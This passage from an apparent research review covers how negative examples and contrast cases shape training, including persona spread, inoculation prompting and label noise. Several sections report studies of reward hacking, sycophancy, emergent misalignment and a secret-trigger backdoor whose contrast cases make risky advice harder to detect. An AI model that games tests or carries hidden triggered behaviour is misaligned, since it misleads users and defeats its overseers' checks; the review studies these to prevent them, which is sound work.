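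| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC, Mistral-7B | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 |
| ARC, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 |
| ARC, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 |
| HellaSwag, Mistral-7B | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| HellaSwag, Mistral-7B-Instruct | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
| HellaSwag, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

On ARC, most of the gain came suddenly, between 64 and 256 negative examples. Going from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points with only eight more updates, while doubling the number of positive examples added less than one point on average. A few dozen wrong answers can't teach a model much science, so Hamdan and Yuret conclude that the model already had the knowledge and that the negative examples made it usable. Positive examples were hardly needed, since accuracy rose similarly when the untrained model replaced the positive adapter.

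They then compared three kinds of wrong answer. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", a plausible wrong answer is "salt water", one of its options. An irrelevant one is "reduce the energy requirements", a wrong answer to a different ARC question. An unrelated one is "is playing the piano", from HellaSwag. Plausible answers helped most and unrelated ones least, in line with Winston's work on near-misses. But even unrelated answers raised accuracy to about 70%, higher than SFT on right answers alone.

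The answer probabilities on test questions help explain the ranking. The positive adapter made right answers more likely but hardly reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones. The negative adapter made those wrong answers much more likely and the right ones less likely, although its training data contained no right answers.

The gain from unrelated answers suggests that part of the effect is calibration. A model's probability for an answer depends partly on how common the phrase is, so a common wrong answer can score higher than a rare right one. An adapter trained on answers unrelated to their questions should learn roughly how probable an answer is regardless of the question. Subtracting its log-probability would correct for common phrases without information about which answers are wrong. On this reading, calibration explains about 4 of the 15 points Likra gained over SFT, and the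 plausibility of the wrong answers explains the other 11.

The comparison with SFT also changes how the model chooses an answer, from a single probability to a ratio of two probabilities. A better positive-only control would subtract the untrained model's log-probability from the positive adapter's, which gives a ratio without training on wrong answers. On HellaSwag, the negative adapter may also have learned partly to recognise machine-written text, because a language model wrote the test's wrong endings.

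Likra can score answers it is given but can't easily generate its own, so the experiments don't show whether training on the same wrong answers would improve the text a model generates.

### How negatives keep inputs apart

Representation learning offers more evidence on the choice of negatives. It trains an encoder, a network that turns each image or text into a vector, so that related items get similar vectors. Two related items, called a positive pair, might be differently cropped and coloured copies of one photograph, or a search query and a passage that answers it. If training only pulls positive pairs together, the encoder can meet that goal by giving every input the same vector, which makes the vectors useless. Researchers call this failure collapse.

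Contrastive learning prevents collapse by adding negatives, usually other items drawn at random. Its standard loss, InfoNCE, comes from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It makes the encoder pick an item's true partner out of $N$ candidates. In its usual form today, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

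where $s^+$ is the item's similarity to its partner and $s_k$ its similarity to the $k$-th negative. The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities. A collapsed encoder gives every candidate the same similarity, so it can only guess, and its loss is $\log N$. With 255 negatives this is about 5.5, and any encoder that ranks the true partner reliably above the others does better.

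When the negatives are random, the best score for a candidate $x$ is proportional to $p(x \mid c)/p(x)$, which measures how much more probable $x$ is as the partner of item $c$ than in general. The unrelated wrong answers in Hamdan and Yuret's experiment should give roughly the same ratio. An encoder can therefore learn from random negatives which things go together, but few of these negatives are close enough to the correct match that the encoder is likely to confuse them.

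The loss gives the close cases most of the weight. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, show that the share of the total downward push that falls on negative $k$ is

$$r_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

The table shows these shares for three negatives with similarities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.

| Temperature | Similarity 0.8 | Similarity 0.4 | Similarity 0 |
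| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47% | 32% | 21% |
| 0.2 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 0.07 | 99.7% | 0.3% | less than 0.01% |

When Wang and Liu pushed all negatives away equally, the encoder did much worse on later tasks. It became competitive again when they still pushed equally but used only the hardest negatives. This is good evidence that most of the benefit comes from hard negatives. But training can concentrate on them too much. With the temperature close to zero, only the nearest negative counted, and the encoder learned nothing useful. In a collection of unlabelled photographs, the nearest negative to a picture of a dog is often another dog, and pushing the two apart destroys a similarity that the encoder should keep.

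An easy negative gets almost no push from InfoNCE, so it is merely wasted, whereas in DPO it can cause squeezing.

### Learning without negatives

In 2020, two methods learned good image vectors without any negatives. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced BYOL, which trains one network to predict the vector that a second network gives to another altered copy of the same image. The second network, called the target, is a slowly moving average of the first, and the loss does not update it directly. Only the first network has a predictor, a small extra module that makes the prediction.

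Grill and colleagues tested each part with and without negatives. They measured how accurately a simple classifier could use the vectors to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, where random guessing is right 0.1% of the time.

| Parts present | With negatives | Without negatives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predictor and target network | 70.9 | 72.5 |
| Target network only | 70.7 | 0.2 |
| Predictor only | 69.1 | 0.3 |
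| Neither | 69.4 | 0.1 |

Each row is close to a positive-only control. Every version works with negatives, but only the version with both other parts avoids collapse without them. Adding negatives to that version slightly reduces accuracy. The reduction seems to come from tuning, because the version with negatives matched BYOL once Grill and colleagues adjusted its temperature.

*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam, which also drops the moving average. One encoder processes both copies of the image, and each update treats one of the two vectors as fixed. SimSiam reached 67.7% accuracy, but only 0.1% when the gradient could flow through both vectors. The 67.7% result seems to conflict with the "predictor only" row above, but Grill and colleagues also got the predictor-only version to work, reaching 66.5%, by making the predictor learn faster.

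Methods that dropped negatives did not always learn better vectors than contrastive methods. In Chen and He's own comparison after 800 epochs, BYOL and SimSiam, which use no negatives, scored 74.3% and 71.3%, while the contrastive methods MoCo v2 and SimCLR scored 72.2% and 70.4%.

Chen and He could not explain why SimSiam avoids collapse, and *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) still describes the question as an active research topic. Some newer methods prevent collapse explicitly. *LeJEPA* (2025), for example, adds a loss term that spreads the vectors evenly in all directions. A related family of methods uses losses based on the covariance between the vectors' coordinates. Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the duality between contrastive and non-contrastive self-supervised learning*, found that these losses can be equivalent to contrastive ones under limited assumptions. Lee and Lee (2025),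 in *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient*, built an indirect contrastive effect into BYOL and SimSiam, and neither collapsed even without a predictor.

Preventing collapse therefore does not require negatives, though something else has to keep the vectors apart. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) reports that negative-free methods now dominate training on images alone, and extends the approach to images paired with text. In a language model, the softmax already keeps responses apart, so negative examples in fine-tuning serve instead to identify particular mistakes. BYOL's success does not show that a model can learn about those mistakes without negatives.

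### Hard and false negatives in search

Search systems that compare vectors still rely heavily on negatives. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) traces the effect of better negatives on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries. Each query scores one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none is in the top ten, and the scores are averaged. Systems trained with random negatives scored 0.261. Negatives that shared words with the query raised this to 0.299, and passages that the system had wrongly ranked near the top raised it to 0.330.

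The hardest candidates are often false negatives, good items labelled as bad. People usually mark only one or two relevant passages per query, and training treats the rest as irrelevant. Wischounig and colleagues cite an estimate that 70% of the unmarked passages ranked near the top are relevant. *ARHN* (2026) points out that such errors give conflicting gradients, which push a query's vector away from text that answers it.

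To measure the harm, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, had GPT-4o check the hard negatives in seven training datasets. In MS MARCO, it found at least one false negative for more than half of the queries (the text gives 56%, but the paper's counts imply 67%). In a dataset of scientific papers, the figure was about 3%. The team then either removed the false negatives or relabelled them as positives. The table shows ranking quality, on a scale from 0 to 100, for 16 search tasks and for the seven of these least like the training data.

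| Model and tasks | Original labels | False negatives removed | Relabelled as positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E5, all tasks | 50.8 | 51.1 | 51.5 |
| E5, unfamiliar tasks | 42.5 | 43.1 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all tasks | 50.4 | 50.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unfamiliar tasks | 44.1 | 43.3 | 45.4 |

Thakur and colleagues found that removing the false negatives helped E5 slightly and made Qwen slightly worse, so most of the gain from relabelling came from the extra positive examples. Wischounig and colleagues report much larger gains from dealing with false negatives, such as a rise from 0.330 to 0.370 on MS MARCO, but that figure compares two different systems. Thakur and colleagues changed only the data, so their smaller estimate is more reliable.

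Developers now try to choose negatives that are hard but not too hard. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), on models that search images of document pages, uses the candidates most similar to the query, excluding any that score 95% or more of the true match's similarity. If the true match scores 0.80, the cutoff is 0.76. Thakur and colleagues object that a fixed percentage ignores differences between queries. *RzenEmbed* (2025) instead compares each negative with the true match and leaves it out of the InfoNCE sum if the two are too similar. *Conan-Embedding-v2* (2025) rechecks negatives throughout training and replaces those that are no longer hard for the current model.

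### Mislabelled preference pairs

Preference datasets contain false negatives too. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from UltraFeedback in which the prompt asked only for a category number. Both responses began with the right number, 13. The rejected one added a short explanation, while the chosen one went on to a long series of other problems and got some of them wrong.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* that 20 to 40% of the labels in real preference datasets are usually wrong. To measure the harm, they swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a further share of pairs. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the DPO model to the SFT model it started from.

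| Model and task | No added swaps | 20% swapped | 40% swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B, dialogue | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, summaries | 72.2 | 64.6 | 56.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, dialogue | 75.4 | 68.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B, summaries | 73.9 | 65.4 | 54.5 |

Swapping 40% of the labels lowered performance by 16 to 19 points. Each swap turns a good response into a negative example and a bad response into a positive one, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from false negatives.

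DPO is sensitive to mislabelled pairs because it weights each pair's gradient by $\sigma(-\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Suppose the model has learned the right preference well enough that $\Delta$ is 2 on correctly labelled pairs. On a similar pair with swapped labels, $\Delta$ is −2. The correct pair has a weight of 0.12 and the swapped one 0.88, so each mislabelled pair has about seven times as much influence as a correct one.

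To counter this, Wang and colleagues changed the loss to

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is the assumed share of wrong labels. With $\eta = 0$ this is the DPO loss. With $\eta = 0.2$, the weight of the swapped pair falls from 0.88 to 0.23. In the Llama dialogue experiment, the new loss scored 90.8, 90.4 and 85.6 at the three levels of noise. But a correctly labelled pair that the model gets badly wrong also has a large negative $\Delta$, so it loses weight too. The loss can't distinguish a hard example from a mislabelled one.

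Corrections for label noise may also fail when the errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compared random label swaps with swaps that depended on length and made shorter responses look better. When length-based swaps made at least 20% of the labels wrong, an existing correction called Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO. Human labelling errors often follow a pattern too, such as favouring longer answers.

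Another option is to clean the data first. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four preference datasets. One of the best was to remove a pair when most of six reward models scored the rejected response higher. On all four datasets, removing these pairs worked better than swapping their labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, removal raised the trained model's average reward from 6.32 to 8.48, while swapping lowered it to 3.18. Reward models both selected the data and scored the result, so shared biases may account for part of the gain. However, GPT-4o's judgements also favoured removal on every dataset.

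Yeh and Li read 50 of the flagged pairs in one dataset and found that many had a vague prompt and two poor responses. Swapping the labels of such a pair only makes the other poor response the positive example. But in search data, a false negative is a passage that answers the query, which would explain why relabelling worked best there.

### What makes a negative informative

A negative example teaches most when it is plausible, correctly labelled and likely under the current model. These properties conflict, because the most plausible candidates are also the ones most often mislabelled. Suppose the push on a candidate is proportional to its probability $p$, and that the candidate has a chance $q$ of actually being good. If pushing down a good response does as much harm as pushing down a bad one does good, the expected benefit is proportional to $p(1-q) - pq = p(1-2q)$. With some invented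 numbers:

| Candidate | $p$ | $q$ | Expected benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Near-miss | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Closest match | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

The near-miss is the best negative here. The closest match does harm because it is more likely to be good than bad. The 95% rule in search roughly filters out such candidates. Checking the labels more accurately lowers $q$ and makes harder negatives safe to use.

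Because $p$ depends on the current model, on-policy negatives have an advantage over wrong answers that only people find plausible. For example, the wrong options in ARC are tempting because people wrote them for a test, but a particular model might never produce them.

Near-misses have a further drawback when training penalises a whole response, because the penalty also falls on its correct steps, as Deng and colleagues found. Hamdan and Yuret's method avoids this by training a separate adapter on the wrong answers, so they can't change the probabilities in the positive adapter. A model that has to write its own answers has no such separation, and a near-miss is most useful to it when training penalises only the wrong part, as in Setlur and colleagues' step-level method.

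## How negatives and contrast cases affect spread across personas

Even a well-chosen negative example mainly affects replies to the kind of prompt it comes with. A behaviour that developers train under one system prompt can still appear under others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such behaviour that reached ordinary users.

ChatGPT used to offer a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for a playful, nerdy mentor. OpenAI trained it with a reward for answers in that style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI later audited, this reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins than for other answers to the same problem. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

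OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, goblin mentions increased by nearly the same proportion with and without that prompt. Some of the model's outputs also went into later SFT data, where OpenAI found many mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. It does not report testing each fix separately, so we can't tell how much each one helped.

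### Why training under one prompt affects others

When developers fine-tune a model under a fixed system prompt, the loss includes only replies under that prompt, so it doesn't constrain replies under other prompts. How those other replies change depends on which parameters the prompts share.

In a toy model, the log-odds of mentioning a goblin under system prompt $s$ are $-5 + a + b_s$, where $a$ is shared by all prompts and $b_s$ is specific to $s$. Both start at zero, which gives a goblin rate of 0.7%. To reach 73% under the training prompt, the log-odds must rise by 6. Gradient descent changes $a$ and $b_s$ equally, because they have the same effect on the loss. So $a$ rises by 3, and the rate under every other prompt rises to 12%.

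Now suppose we add contrast cases, ordinary replies under $k$ other prompts, that keep the log-odds under those prompts at −5. The smallest change that fits all the data then has $a = 6/(k+2)$.

| Prompts with contrast cases | Change in $a$ | Rate under training prompt | Rate under an unseen prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 73% | 12% |
| 1 | 2 | 73% | 5% |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 2% |

A preference pair that favours a goblin reply over an ordinary one under the training prompt raises $a$ and $b_s$ together, just as SFT does, so its rejected response doesn't limit spread in this way. To do that, the rejected response would have to be a goblin reply under a different prompt.

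When events are rare, raising their probabilities by the same proportion shifts their log-odds by nearly the same amount. In the toy model, OpenAI's finding therefore means that training changed almost only the shared term.

### Distance from the default persona

In the Persona Hierarchy Model of Zhao and colleagues, all personas share a default persona, which is how the model behaves without a system prompt. Other prompts add local personas on top of it. If the training prompt elicits a persona close to the default, training changes the default and the behaviour spreads. If the prompt elicits a distant persona, the behaviour should stay local.

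Zhao and colleagues tested this on 120 fine-tuned models. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours, each under 15 system prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, sycophancy, and reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They measured the narrowness of a behaviour as

$$\Delta(s_{\text{tr}}) = B(s_{\text{tr}}) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|} \sum_{s \in \mathcal{S}} B(s)$$

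where $s_{\text{tr}}$ is the training prompt, $B(s)$ is how often the trained model shows the behaviour under prompt $s$, and $\mathcal{S}$ contains the other test prompts, except any that ask for the behaviour. For Qwen3-4B's goblin training under "You are a helpful assistant", the narrowness was $56.0 - 39.4 = 16.6$ points.

Before any fine-tuning, 10,000 web texts were run through the model under each system prompt, and the model's hidden vectors at the last input token were averaged. A prompt's distance is the cosine distance between its average and the average with no system prompt. Behaviours trained under more distant prompts stayed narrower, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Even for Qwen, distance accounts for only about half of the variation in narrowness.

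The correlation could have other causes, so they also tested the effect of moving a prompt closer to the default. They first trained Qwen to respond to web texts under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt, then trained the target behaviours under the playful prompt. The narrowness of reward hacking fell from 18.5 points to −0.1 and that of sycophancy from 26.0 to 5.6, but that of goblin mentions fell only from 61.9 to 51.3.

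The playful mentor prompt is the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. When Qwen3-4B was trained to mention goblins under this prompt, the habit stayed mostly confined to it, whereas in ChatGPT the habit spread to other prompts. Earlier training may explain the difference, since OpenAI's models go through many stages of training. When Zhao and colleagues first trained Qwen to mention goblins without a system prompt, the sycophancy it later learned under other prompts spread further, and its narrowness fell from 20.7 to 7.4. The goblins in OpenAI's SFT data are another likely cause of the spread in ChatGPT.

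### Replaying ordinary replies

"You are a helpful assistant" is a generic prompt, and behaviours trained under it spread widely. To confine them, Zhao and colleagues added a penalty they call persona-preserving regularization:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid \varnothing, x) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \varnothing, x)\bigr)$$

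Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the SFT loss under the training prompt, $\varnothing$ means no system prompt, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model. Apart from a constant, the divergence equals $-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid \varnothing, x)$, which is the SFT loss on the original model's own replies. A simpler version, called replay, adds samples of these replies to the training data. Replay produced the drop in Qwen's goblin mentions from 39.4% to 4.0%.

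The replayed replies are contrast cases, not rejected responses. The table gives each behaviour's rate under the training prompt, then its average rate under the other prompts, in percent.

| Model and behaviour | Task data only | With KL penalty | With replay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0 / 39.4 | 61.0 / 4.5 | 62.7 / 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, reward hacking | 69.0 / 69.5 | 74.2 / 10.7 | 85.1 / 9.2 |
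| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1 / 50.5 | 64.0 / 6.1 | 64.7 / 5.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward hacking | 87.9 / 87.1 | 86.7 / 24.5 | 86.7 / 25.0 |

The two versions perform about equally well, as expected from their nearly identical objectives. Both use contrast cases from a single context, yet they protect more than a dozen other contexts. This effect is stronger than the toy model gives for one contrast prompt, but it is consistent with a shared default persona. If the log-odds without a system prompt depend only on $a$, keeping them fixed also keeps $a$ fixed, so the log-odds on unseen prompts do not change.

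The runs without contrast cases use the same task data, so they partly serve as a positive-only control. But they also have less training data overall. Another run, with the same amount of unrelated text added, would show whether the replies in the contrast cases have to be the model's own and come from the default context.

Contrast cases can also make a harmful behaviour harder to notice. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on risky financial advice under system prompts meant to act as secret triggers, such as "The session number is 849172". Without the penalty, the models gave misaligned answers to general questions about 42% of the time even when the trigger was absent. The penalty reduced this to about 3%, but the rate with the trigger stayed near 60%.

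### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is another way to limit spread, and it needs no additional examples. Developers put a request for the undesired behaviour in the prompt during training and remove it afterwards. In the toy model, the log-odds of goblins might start at 0 under a prompt that asks for them. The log-odds then have to rise by only 1 for the rate to reach 73%, so $a$ rises by 0.5 and the rate under other prompts reaches only 1.1%.

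This explanation holds only if the prompt elicits the behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this on models trained to write insecure code. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour also behaves badly in unrelated settings. A prompt that described the insecure code prevented emergent misalignment, while a placebo prompt with very similar wording did not.

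Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers. Without any defence, the trained model scored 91.9 out of 100 for malice. Adding random sentences to the training prompts left 97% of the effect in place, and adding neutral instructions left 95%. Instructions that asked for malice, drawn at random from a set of three, reduced the score to 31.5, and using a single fixed instruction of this kind prevented nearly all of the effect.

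But inoculation also kept the model from learning other features of the data. When every malicious answer was in capital letters, the undefended model wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, while the one trained with three inoculation prompts wrote only 54.8%. A single prompt blocked the capitals even more strongly. Some of the protection came from an association with the training context. When Grant and colleagues changed the system prompt at test time, most of the remaining malice disappeared.

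Zhao and colleagues compared inoculation with their own penalty, persona-preserving regularization, in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose flawed grader accepted any answer that defined its own passing test. The ordinary KL penalty keeps the model close to the original under the training prompt, while persona-preserving regularization keeps it close when there is no system prompt. The table averages their results over four test prompts, one of which forbade reward hacking.

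| Training | Problems solved | Reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| GRPO | 44.0% | 50.0% |
| GRPO with ordinary KL penalty | 40.3% | 0% |
| GRPO with inoculation prompt | 39.1% | 37.6% |
| GRPO with persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | less than 0.1% |

On average, inoculation reduced reward hacking only somewhat and removed the gain in accuracy. But the differences in accuracy and the gap in reward hacking between inoculation and plain GRPO are fairly small compared with the variation between runs. Only the two KL penalties clearly prevented reward hacking.

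In this experiment, persona-preserving regularization reversed the order of the two models in the KL divergence, so the penalty applied to replies that the current model wrote and lowered the probability of those that the original model would rarely have written. This makes the penalty more like a negative example from a context outside training than the replayed replies are. The regularization also suppressed reward hacking under the training prompt itself. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model rarely discovered how to hack the reward, whereas SFT demonstrates the behaviour directly.

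### Where to put the contrast cases

The closest thing to a controlled test of contrast cases comes from Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. They worked with training data that combined a desired trait with an undesired one. For example, one model was supposed to learn to answer confidently from examples that were mostly in verse. In each of six such setups, 5% of the examples were clean, meaning that they showed the desired trait without the other. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained on exactly the same examples in three ways:

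1. Every example had the inoculation prompt.
2. The clean examples had a standard "helpful assistant" prompt instead.
3. The clean examples had a variety of ordinary prompts instead.

In all three, the other 95% kept the inoculation prompt. On average, the second version showed less of the undesired trait under prompts that didn't request it, and more of the desired trait. The third version reduced the undesired trait further. This agrees with the toy model, in which contrast cases under more prompts protect unseen prompts better. For the poetic style, however, using the single standard prompt for clean examples led to more unwanted verse than inoculating every example.

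The full method, stratified inoculation prompting, also repeats the clean examples until they make up a quarter of the training. Repetition alone doesn't explain its results, because it did better than a control that repeated the same examples equally often but gave them all the inoculation prompt.

The clean examples have to be free of the undesired trait. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced some of them with examples that had it, the trait became much more common. The opposite error, putting clean examples under the inoculation prompt, made little difference outside that prompt. The clean examples also have to show the behaviour that developers want to keep. One model was meant to learn to answer in French but not in capital letters. When its contrast cases had neither trait, it avoided the capitals but hardly learned to answer in French.

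Near-miss examples can further narrow the conditions under which a trait appears. In another experiment, the undesired examples had a password in their prompt, and some of the clean examples had a wrong password. Under the inoculation prompt, the trained model then showed the undesired trait much more with the correct password than with any wrong or slightly altered one.

Adding more distinct clean examples seems to help less consistently. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tested the stratified method with a larger pool of these examples on models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. In a reward-hacking task, the score for unwanted behaviour fell from 31.3 to 22.2 out of 100 for OLMo, but by less than 3 points for Qwen and Gemma. The rate of sycophancy about arithmetic rose from 17.7% to 20.1% for Qwen and was almost unchanged for OLMo.

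### Behaviour that remains under some prompts

Contrast cases can reduce a behaviour in ordinary tests without removing it from the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Training on insecure code alone causes misaligned answers to many unrelated questions. But even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, less than 0.4% of answers in the standard test were misaligned. Since this mixture contained nearly as much insecure code as the pure dataset, the ordinary chat must account for most of the difference.

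When Dubiński and colleagues then asked the same questions with a system prompt telling the model to format its answers as Python strings, 25.0% of answers were misaligned. The rate was still 22.3% when only 20% of the training examples were insecure code. Misalignment still appeared under prompts resembling code after further training on up to 10,000 examples of ordinary chat.

Inoculation has a similar weakness. The inoculation prompt brings the behaviour back, and so can harmless prompts with a similar form or even prompts with the opposite meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives the behaviour more strongly when its hidden states are closer to those of the inoculation prompt, and that similarity in wording is a weaker predictor. Zhao and colleagues also used distance between hidden states to predict where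 a behaviour would appear.

Africa and Holmes tried to make the trigger impossible to type. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary and trained only that token's vectors, using about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the undesired trait and one without. They then used the token as the inoculation prompt and removed it before deployment. With the stratified method, typing the English inoculation prompt made 12 to 32% of answers misaligned on the main tasks where the test was informative, compared with at most 8% with the new token.

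A control token without the training on pairs worked less well, because users could bring the trait back by typing something that looked like the token. So the token's learned meaning mattered, though no version learned that meaning from positive examples alone. The method also failed on two other tasks. For Qwen, typing a request for sycophancy worked 61.5% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the stratified method, and a request for harassment raised the harassment score to 50.0, compared with 25.4. On some models, attackers with access to the weights could recover part of the trait, which suggests that the method hides the behaviour instead of deleting it.

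### Stories with contrasting characters

System prompts are only one way to set up a persona. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), models took on traits from human characters in short stories. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on 6,000 stories in which one person helps another. In some, the person asking for help becomes insulting and the helper starts to give subtly harmful advice. The rest are contrast cases, in which both people stay polite and the advice is good.

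After training on polite stories and only 100 harmful ones, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of ordinary conversations where the user became rude, compared with 0.9% after training on polite stories alone. It never did so when the user stayed polite. Every run included the polite stories, so it is unclear whether they limited the harmful advice to rude users. The harmful stories might also have taught the model this distinction, since the helper in them gives good advice until the insult.

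A second set of experiments on another model, Kimi-K2.6, paired opposite characters. In one dataset, half the stories had a helpful character who talked about bees when told not to do something, and the other half had a dismissive character who talked about crows. The trained model used the helpful character's response in about 50% of tests and the dismissive character's in about 10%. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the preference reversed. The researchers also swapped the animals to make sure one wasn't simply easier to learn.

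This shows that a persona takes on more from characters that resemble it. It doesn't show whether the opposing stories limited the spread, because the two characters always appeared together in training. If the model talked about crows much more often after training on the dismissive stories alone, that would be evidence that the helpful character's stories had limited the spread. Without that comparison, the 10% may be how much a helpful model takes on from any dismissive character.

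### Rejected responses in character training

All the contrast cases so far are texts that the model imitates. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) instead used rejected responses to give models a new default character. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, such as sarcastic, loving or poetic. The chosen responses were answers that a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, gave in character. The rejected responses were ordinary answers to the same prompts from the model being trained. After DPO with an added SFT term and a KL penalty, they trained each model with SFT on its own reflections and conversations in character.

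Maiya and colleagues measured the effect by letting the model choose between two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and having a judge identify its choice from its reply. They converted many of these choices into ratings for about 150 traits. Ratings rose for the desired traits and fell for opposite ones, although the written statements described only the desired behaviour. But because the ratings came from pairwise choices, some had to fall when others rose. It is informative that the opposite traits were among those that fell, but this doesn't show that the rejected responses caused the fall, since SFT on the chosen answers might have had the same effect.

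Maiya and colleagues compare DPO alone with the full method, but never remove the rejected responses. The clearest gain they report comes from the second stage, which uses only positive examples. They started conversations with an ordinary reply from the original model, then asked the trained model for more. A classifier scored how recognisably the trained model returned to its persona, with 1 being perfect. The score rose from 0.79 after DPO to 0.95 after the full training for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

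The new character carried over only partly to other settings. The LessWrong post *character trained models can struggle to generalise* tested the same models on emails they wrote as agents with access to tools. The classifier's scores were 0.86 to 0.94 in chat but 0.29 to 0.55 for the emails. After DPO alone, the email scores were 0.18 to 0.26, compared with about 0.09 for guessing. Models may also show less of their character in emails generally, so the change of setting may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, the rejected responses in the first stage were not enough to carry the character across.

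A direct test would start from a run with only positive examples of one persona, then add rejected responses that show the same behaviour under related personas. None of these studies did this. In the closest comparison, Dymkiewicz and colleagues moved positive examples from one prompt to another.

### Suppressing personas outside the training data

Training against one persona can affect many others. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, studied how a prompt alone can change a model's persona. When the prompt contains harmless-looking biographical facts about a person, the model begins to answer as that person. With 32 facts, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took on the identity of harmful figures, such as dictators and fictional villains, in 93% of tests, and of harmless figures, such as Marie Curie or Mozart, in 97%.

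To prevent this, they sampled the model's answers to questions without any biographical facts, then trained it by SFT to give the same answers when facts about Hitler preceded the questions. Only 200 such examples, mixed with 200 ordinary instructions, reduced identity adoption to 0% for all 44 personas they tested, including 20 harmless ones. Training with facts about Gandhi instead gave the same result. The model had evidently learned to ignore such biographical facts in general, rather than to avoid harmful people.

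These are again contrast cases, because the model imitates its own ordinary answers and training never directly penalises an answer in Hitler's voice. Whether the result is too broad depends on what developers want. A model that ignores a few facts about Hitler is safer, but a user might want it to answer as Mozart. The experiment also overstates how general the effect is, because the four test questions were among the 19 used in training and the model could have learned fixed answers to them. There was also no control trained on only the 200 ordinary instructions.

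A method that instead matched the model's attention patterns with and without the facts was less thorough, reducing the adoption of harmful identities from 93% to 49% and of harmless ones from 97% to 52%. Its effect was therefore not specific to harmful identities either. On questions about power and other people's lives, a judge's safety score rose from 11 to 49 out of 100 under harmful personas and from 90 to 98 under harmless ones.

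The same technique can remove a trigger left by inoculation. Gautam and colleagues trained inoculated models to give the same answers with the inoculation prompt as they gave without it. Misaligned answers under that prompt fell to nearly zero, and paraphrases of the prompt also stopped triggering them.

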